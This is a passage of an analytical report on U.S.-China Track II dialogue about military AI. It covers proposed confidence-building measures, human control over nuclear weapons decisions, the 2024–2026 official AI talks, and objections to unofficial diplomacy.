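| Crisis communication | Protection of official channels against AI-generated fakes | Whether a message is genuine |
| Restraint | Human authorization for any use of weapons in peacetime encounters | Very little |
| Restraint | No use of AI to interfere with the other's NC3 | Very little |

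The first six proposals mainly require communication. Neither army would have to give up a weapon or let inspectors into its bases. The proposals still depend on honesty, since a procedure for reporting accidents achieves nothing if a government hides them. But a government loses little by following the procedure, even if its rival does not.

The two pledges of restraint are harder to rely on. A sailor on another ship cannot see whether a person or a program authorized a shot. The pledge to require human approval might still be worth making, because it applies only to peacetime encounters, where a short delay should do less harm than it would in battle. The NC3 pledge is also hard to verify, because a government that found an intruder in its nuclear communications might never learn whether the intruder had used AI. Nor does the pledge cover interference without AI.

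In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi Haotian (2026) later gave a more detailed version of the measure on unintended effects, proposing a channel used only to clarify what had happened. Officials would use it to establish whether an AI-related anomaly was real, whether someone had faked it and whether it was spreading, and would leave blame for later. He suggested a short template for the information to exchange.

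After the sinking in the strait, the patrol boat's owner could report when the fault began, which systems it affected, how confident officials were about who or what had caused it, any signs of spoofing (fake signals), and what they had done to contain it. The other government would then have a reason to wait before sending drones. But an attacker could use the same channel to pass off a deliberate strike as an accident. Sun wanted crisis channels to include technical means of telling failures from hostile acts. That would help, but the evidence might expose how the weapon works, which is the problem Kahl had described.

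### Human control that exists only on paper

Sun thought Sisson's model needed more detail about the people who work with these systems. He distinguished three arrangements. A person "in the loop" must approve an action, a person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and a system with people "out of the loop" acts without approval or supervision. He argued that nuclear command and the identification of targets for lethal attacks should always have someone in or on the loop. He thought some surveillance and supply systems could gradually work without constant human control, provided they are reliable and people can later trace what the systems did.

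Sun also warned that in many systems that officially keep a person in or on the loop, that person gives only "formal approval or symbolic oversight" and has little real chance to intervene. He wanted armies to be able to demonstrate that human control is genuine. Nominal control is a serious problem for Kahl's pledge on peacetime encounters, because an officer who approves every shot a program recommends would technically satisfy it. An army could record how long its officers take to decide and how often they refuse, but it would probably not want to show those records to a rival.

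The distinction between lethal and supporting systems may also offer less protection than Sun's examples imply. A surveillance system that cannot fire can still give an officer false information about an approaching ship, and the officer may then decide to shoot based on that information.

Sun suggested keeping a detailed log of errors that engineers understand, sorted by type and impact. For errors they cannot explain, he wanted regular reports on cases where a system's decisions differed sharply from what people expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target. Each army could do this without waiting for an agreement.

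### Whether trust has to come first

Xiao thought the main obstacle was political. She used the concept of the security dilemma, which the American political scientist John Herz described in 1950. It explains the kind of arms race that Meserole feared. States have no higher authority to protect them and can't be sure what other states intend, so each arms for its own safety and alarms the rest.

Xiao saw the same pattern in AI. No binding treaty covers the technology, American officials fear China's rise, and Chinese officials see U.S. export controls as an attempt to hold their country back. She concluded that rebuilding basic trust was "the only viable path forward". Her argument is strong because the effect of even a harmless measure depends on how the other side interprets it. A government that expects hostility may see notification of a drone exercise as a threat, or a request for testing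 documents as espionage.

Xiao and Sun both recommended "red lines", but they used the term differently. Sun meant military uses of AI that all major powers would treat as forbidden. Xiao meant areas too sensitive for the two countries to cooperate in. She wanted each side to state these areas clearly and stop expanding them, so that the two could work together on everything else, such as AI safety principles. If both governments agreed to "draw red lines", they might therefore expect different things.

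Historical evidence weighs against making trust a precondition. Kahl pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear arms during the Cold War. In CISS's June 2026 collection, Dong Ting described the hotline the two countries set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy had taken nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The hotline resolved no fundamental dispute, but Dong wrote that it more than once gave leaders a few hours to avoid an irreversible decision. The two governments needed an interest in avoiding war by mistake, similar to the mutual interest that Edelman said underlies the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

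Xiao's advice was less strict than her conclusion. She wanted to keep official channels open even during crises, and she cited the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons as proof that rivals can agree on matters of survival. In practice, she and Kahl could support many of the same first steps.

Qi's deeper objection to her diagnosis was that China and the United States want to use AI to shift the military balance in their own favor, as well as to be safe. Reassurance can help in a pure security dilemma, where both sides want only safety. But if Qi is right, better understanding might confirm each side's fears, and trust would do less to slow the arms race. Measures against accidents could still work, because neither country gains from a war that starts by mistake.

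In her closing comment, Sisson accepted that her model left out technical detail and politics. She had found most discussion of military AI either too technical for decision-makers or too abstract to guide them, and wanted a simple structure that would lead people to discuss concepts and values instead of trading examples. She aimed to be useful "when the time is right", not to prove or predict anything. That is a reasonable defense of the model as an aid to conversation, but none of the four authors used it to rank real systems, so the article does not show whether Americans and Chinese would produce similar lists.

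### AI in nuclear command

In the 2024 understanding, Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the June 2026 collection, Sun proposed that China and the United States promote this principle at the United Nations and encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. He also suggested extending it to other strategic systems with "high deterrence potential". He did not name any, but thought that Track II talks could begin to define them.

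Any extension would have to account for how quickly some decisions must be made. Leaders may have minutes to decide on a nuclear launch, but a defense against incoming missiles may have only seconds to respond. Requiring a person to approve every action would have greater drawbacks in missile defense.

Sun thought a complete ban on AI in NC3 was unrealistic and wrote that the two sides should also consider AI's possible benefits. For example, AI might help analysts recognize a false alarm sooner. A ban would also rule out that use, and neither country could easily check whether the other was complying. Sun preferred to divide nuclear operations into steps, identify the risks at each one and then agree on red lines.

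The case for going step by step is that a human decision at the end does not remove the risk from AI used earlier. A president who receives a false warning from an AI system may decide freely and still order a catastrophic strike. Qi similarly wrote that the problem is not only who controls "the button", because these human-machine systems use AI at many points.

Some of those points lie outside nuclear command. Zhu Rongsheng observed in 2021 that American officials promised human control over nuclear launches while their air force put AI into the B-2, a nuclear-capable bomber. Sun noted in his reply to Sisson that many missiles, bombers and communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and that trying to separate the two roles could be impractical or even counterproductive. A country that used AI to jam such a satellite in a conventional war might therefore break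 Kahl's NC3 pledge without intending to.

### What the governments have adopted

There is no public sign that either government has adopted any of Kahl's eight measures in full. The closest match is in crisis communication, where Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 summit in Washington to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents, according to China Military Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The published text does not specify whether the channel covers military accidents or what officials must report. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a think-tank proposal from outside the dialogue, had suggested something similar, along with shared definitions and procedures for notifying the other side of incidents.

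At the same summit, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Tserkovny, 2026) reports that they were still negotiating in mid-November and that disagreements within the U.S. administration had slowed the talks. The officers responsible for crisis communication had met in Washington on November 2 and 3, but the Pentagon's account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions no measure specific to AI.

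The militaries also have rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and Kahl's pledge on human authorization would fit naturally among them. They reviewed these rules in Shanghai later that month, but the summary in China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) does not mention AI.

Presidents Trump and Xi made a broader promise. After they met in Shenzhen on November 19, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

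Bessent's two statements differ in scope. A promise about all military decisions would cover a shot from the imagined patrol boat, but a promise about major military actions might not. Kahl's pledge would also cover that shot because it would require a person to authorize any shot in a peacetime encounter.

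## What the dialogue contributed to official U.S.-China talks

Two years before Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise. In Lima on November 16, 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two countries had never made this statement together, and it is the best evidence for the view that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has influenced policy.

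### The nuclear statement

Fu and Allen did not mention nuclear weapons in the points of agreement they published in December 2020. A year later, Zhu Rongsheng reported that the experts' schemes for grading military AI would generally prohibit its use in nuclear weapons. In April 2024, seven months before the U.S. and Chinese presidents met in Lima, Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl wrote in a Brookings article that the two teams had built a "common understanding" that people must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

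At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Kahl said that human control of nuclear launches was one of the dialogue's areas of agreement, and that the team was proud that Biden and Xi had "endorsed this principle". He did not say that the two leaders had taken it from the dialogue. Andrew Forrest, the dialogue's funder, went further and said that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

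The dates do not support Forrest. Brookings published the American glossary eleven weeks before the Lima meeting, but the governments had started negotiating long before that. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement took "more than a year of negotiation". By his account, the talks must have begun by the autumn of 2023, when the terminology group had only just started work. None of the first six terms the group discussed was specifically about nuclear weapons. The glossary may have helped someone near the end of the negotiations, but the statement did not originate with it.

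The American half of the promise also predates the understanding the teams reportedly reached. In 2021 a national commission on AI advised the United States and other key states to affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he suggested such a statement in mid-2021. Defense Department officials found the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would let AI make the decision. The policy nevertheless went into the Nuclear Posture Review, the main public document on U.S. nuclear strategy, in October 2022, two months after the United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment.

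Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the U.S. government then spent "a couple of years" seeking a similar statement from China. As part of this effort, State Department official Paul Dean said publicly in May 2024 that the United States would welcome such a statement from China and Russia, according to The Japan Times (2024).

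Kahl had held a senior Pentagon post before he joined the dialogue, and the American team may simply have brought its government's position to the meetings. If the dialogue had any effect, it was therefore probably on the Chinese side.

The wording offers a small clue in the dialogue's favor:

| Date | Text | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Advice of the U.S. commission | Authorization to use nuclear weapons |
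| October 2022 | U.S. Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions |
| April 2024 | Hass and Kahl on the dialogue | The final decision |
| September 2024 | Document of a summit on military AI in Seoul | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | The decision |

The posture review and the Seoul document cover actions that inform a decision, and these could include the work of an early-warning system. The Lima statement, like the experts' understanding, covers only the decision itself. But the commission had used similarly narrow wording three years earlier, and negotiators looking for terms China would accept could have arrived at it on their own.

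China did not endorse the Seoul document. In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether and how Beijing had changed its mind since then. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese, but said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," referring to the presidents' summit in California a year earlier (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

In his later article, he gave two reasons for the slow negotiations. Chinese officials are skeptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so a bilateral statement would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also mentions months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

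In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued that each country already wanted to keep people in control for its own reasons, and that the governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Their account differs from Sullivan's but is compatible with it, because Beijing may have been reluctant to make the statement alongside Washington even if it never intended to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

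The dialogue may have reduced that reluctance. The hosts sent summary reports to government departments, and Hass and Kahl wrote that the teams worked discreetly partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. Chinese officials may have found the principle easier to accept because Chinese experts had already discussed it with Americans, but no Chinese official is known to have said so. In his article, Sullivan called Track II talks valuable but did not credit them with the statement.

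Other unofficial talks might share any credit. A separate U.S.-China Track II series took up AI around 2018, and its members include Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, one participant, a former senior U.S. official, said that AI would probably not have been among the results of the 2023 summit without Track II dialogues, because officials had to become comfortable with the subject before recommending it to their leaders. The participant described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer", which is a plausible way for ideas to reach a government. However, the participant is anonymous, and the claim about the summit concerns its agenda, not the nuclear statement.

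The experts agreed on the principle before the presidents announced it. The experts plausibly helped make Beijing more receptive to it, but no public evidence shows that they caused the presidents' statement.

The principle has outlasted the administration that negotiated it. Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurances from the incoming Trump team, but in May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the American policy in a report to a nuclear treaty conference. China called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" in its November 2025 arms control white paper. But the Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. Vaddi said doing so would require each country to understand how the other's military uses AI, which both keep secret.

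### The official talks on AI

Biden and Xi had agreed to start government talks on AI at their 2023 summit. Hass and Kahl proposed an agenda the following April, shortly before the talks began. They put military AI first and wanted officials to discuss how human oversight and respect for international law could prevent accidental escalation. They also suggested two sets of shared dangers:

- Attacks that AI makes easier, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, or the release of a dangerous pathogen.
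- Deepfakes and other false media that interfere in the other country's politics. The governments could discuss labels for AI-generated content and a channel for clarifying who had made a video and why.

The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. Hass later called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast. He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve.

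MacCarthy and Schonander attributed part of the problem to the makeup of the delegations. The United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted toward politics and trade. Sullivan, whose administration had arranged the meeting, conceded that it produced no significant results but thought it had identified risks that needed more work.

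The U.S. and Chinese governments arrived in Geneva without a common agenda, even though the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years and two of the Americans had just published a proposed agenda. This counts against any strong claim about the dialogue's influence on the official talks. Experts can suggest what officials should discuss, but they do not choose the delegations or settle the agenda beforehand.

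No further official dialogue on AI took place for more than two years. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new one. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors.

MacCarthy and Schonander thought the turning point came on April 7, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. If they are right, a sudden advance in AI did more to restart the talks than years of unofficial preparation.

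China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The summit in Washington followed within days, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

The two governments used different names for the official dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese government's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". To most specialists, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, so an official who took the American name literally might expect a much narrower discussion. The difference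 is probably harmless here because both governments have explained what they mean, but the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had tried to address this kind of problem with their glossaries.

The incident channel is less clear. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for it.

The governments planned another exchange for November. Bessent said on November 10 that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global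 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

There is no known report of a separate session of the AI dialogue that month, or of any role for members of the Brookings and Tsinghua teams in the new talks. Such a role may be less likely because the talks are part of the trade consultations. The U.S. Treasury and China's commerce ministry have been prominent in those consultations, while the teams' most developed proposals are for armed forces and nuclear commanders.

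### Two agendas for the new talks

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 differed on how much the government talks should cover. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted a modest exchange between technical experts. Xiao Qian of the Chinese team proposed a broader agenda three weeks before the Washington summit. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) takes its three categories of risk from the *International AI Safety Report*.

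| Question | MacCarthy and Schonander | Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers? | Cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; unreliable models that damage critical infrastructure | Misuse by non-state actors; malfunctions; wider effects on children, jobs and education |
| What should the talks produce? | Shared information about testing and safeguards | Similar exchanges, plus voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities, incident reporting and emergency contacts |
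| Should the sides bargain? | No | She proposes mainly voluntary steps |
| What about export controls? | Keep them out of the talks | Avoid new restrictions just before a meeting |

The main disagreement is over how much politics the talks can avoid. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted each country to describe what it does about a danger without asking for anything in return. An American official might explain how a laboratory tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and a Chinese official could adopt the method or ignore it. Neither country would have to verify a promise. MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted to keep China's access to American models, and any pressure on China to restrict open-source AI, out of the talks.

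Xiao thought the obstacles were "less technical than political". Experts may be unwilling to share much with a country that has just imposed sanctions on their own. She therefore asked both governments to moderate their rhetoric and protect researchers from reprisals for taking part. She also criticized Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing for not having publicly set out its own agenda.

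MacCarthy and Schonander thought a crisis-management mechanism with agreed red lines was too much to expect in the next phase. They were too pessimistic about at least part of it, since the presidents announced the incident channel ten weeks later. Xiao's proposal of contact points between agencies would be a simple way to begin. Bessent's description of the November exchange closely resembles the technical discussion MacCarthy and Schonander had in mind. There is no evidence that either article influenced the governments.

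They want to keep export controls separate, but that may be hard. The first meeting was part of consultations that also dealt with tariffs, where officials are used to trading one concession for another.

Both proposals focus less on military AI than Hass and Kahl's did. Xiao warned that a government might mistake a technical failure for an attack, but most of her suggestions concern civilian systems. This may make the talks easier to sustain. It also leaves more of the military agenda to Track II.

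### Objections to Track II

Participants in Track II talks cannot commit their governments to anything, which is the best-known limitation of the format. Hass said he had heard skepticism about such talks inside and outside government. Sullivan wrote that there is "no substitute" for direct talks between governments, even modest ones.

In R. David Edelman's view, this limitation gives governments their deniability. Edelman, who has worked in government, added in the Brookings podcast that officials do not have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question. He said outsiders might contribute better ideas than diplomats, but did not claim that they have better access. This is a good defense of Track II as a place to develop proposals, though it does not show that governments use them.

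Another concern is how independent the Chinese experts are, since several have worked for military or other state institutions. An American may not know whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal opinion or repeating an official position. The same ties could help the dialogue's findings reach people with power, so more independent experts might have less influence. Xiao's criticism of Beijing shows that the Chinese participants do not always follow an official line. It is unclear how much of what they learn reaches Chinese commanders. Jacquelyn Schneider said at the webinar that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either country's military.

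Schneider also described the exchange as uneven. The United States had published policies on the development and use of military AI, while the participants were "still waiting" for comparable public statements from China. American experts could therefore explain their government's rules in detail, while their Chinese counterparts had less to explain or less freedom to do so. China's white paper later that year added only a general commitment to human control. Schneider did not treat the imbalance as a reason to stop the talks. The Americans lose little by discussing public documents, and private talks are more useful when the other side publishes less.

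Unofficial talks about advanced AI can also give away too much, and *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) examines two such dangers. Participants might spread knowledge that helps a rival build more capable systems. For example, training a model on people's judgments of its answers makes it easier to control but also more useful, including to an army. Participants might also reveal how capable their own country's AI is, either deliberately to build trust or accidentally while discussing research priorities, and a rival could exploit any weakness it learned of.

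Guest and Williams thought choosing topics carefully could avoid most of this. They recommended subjects such as national regulation, red lines, possible causes of accidents, and safety methods that do little to make AI more capable. Much of the Brookings–Tsinghua work seems safe by this standard, since the glossaries rely heavily on public documents and the scenarios involve imaginary accidents. The early memos on how AI fails were riskier because an expert with inside knowledge could have revealed a flaw in a real weapon, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

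Guest and Williams did not examine whether attending such talks exposes people to espionage. The former official in the separate Track II series assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, but was not troubled by it, saying, "We actually want to impart information." That is reasonable for messages the Americans want Beijing to hear, but it does not address the risk to information they want to keep private.

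Guest and Williams noted complaints by American policymakers that China demands concessions before it will hold a dialogue, citing Republicans on a congressional committee and an interview with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. These critics might have in mind conditions like Xiao's request for no new sanctions just before official talks. The complaint applies less well to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which continued through several rounds of sanctions. No named critic is known to have argued against this dialogue in particular.
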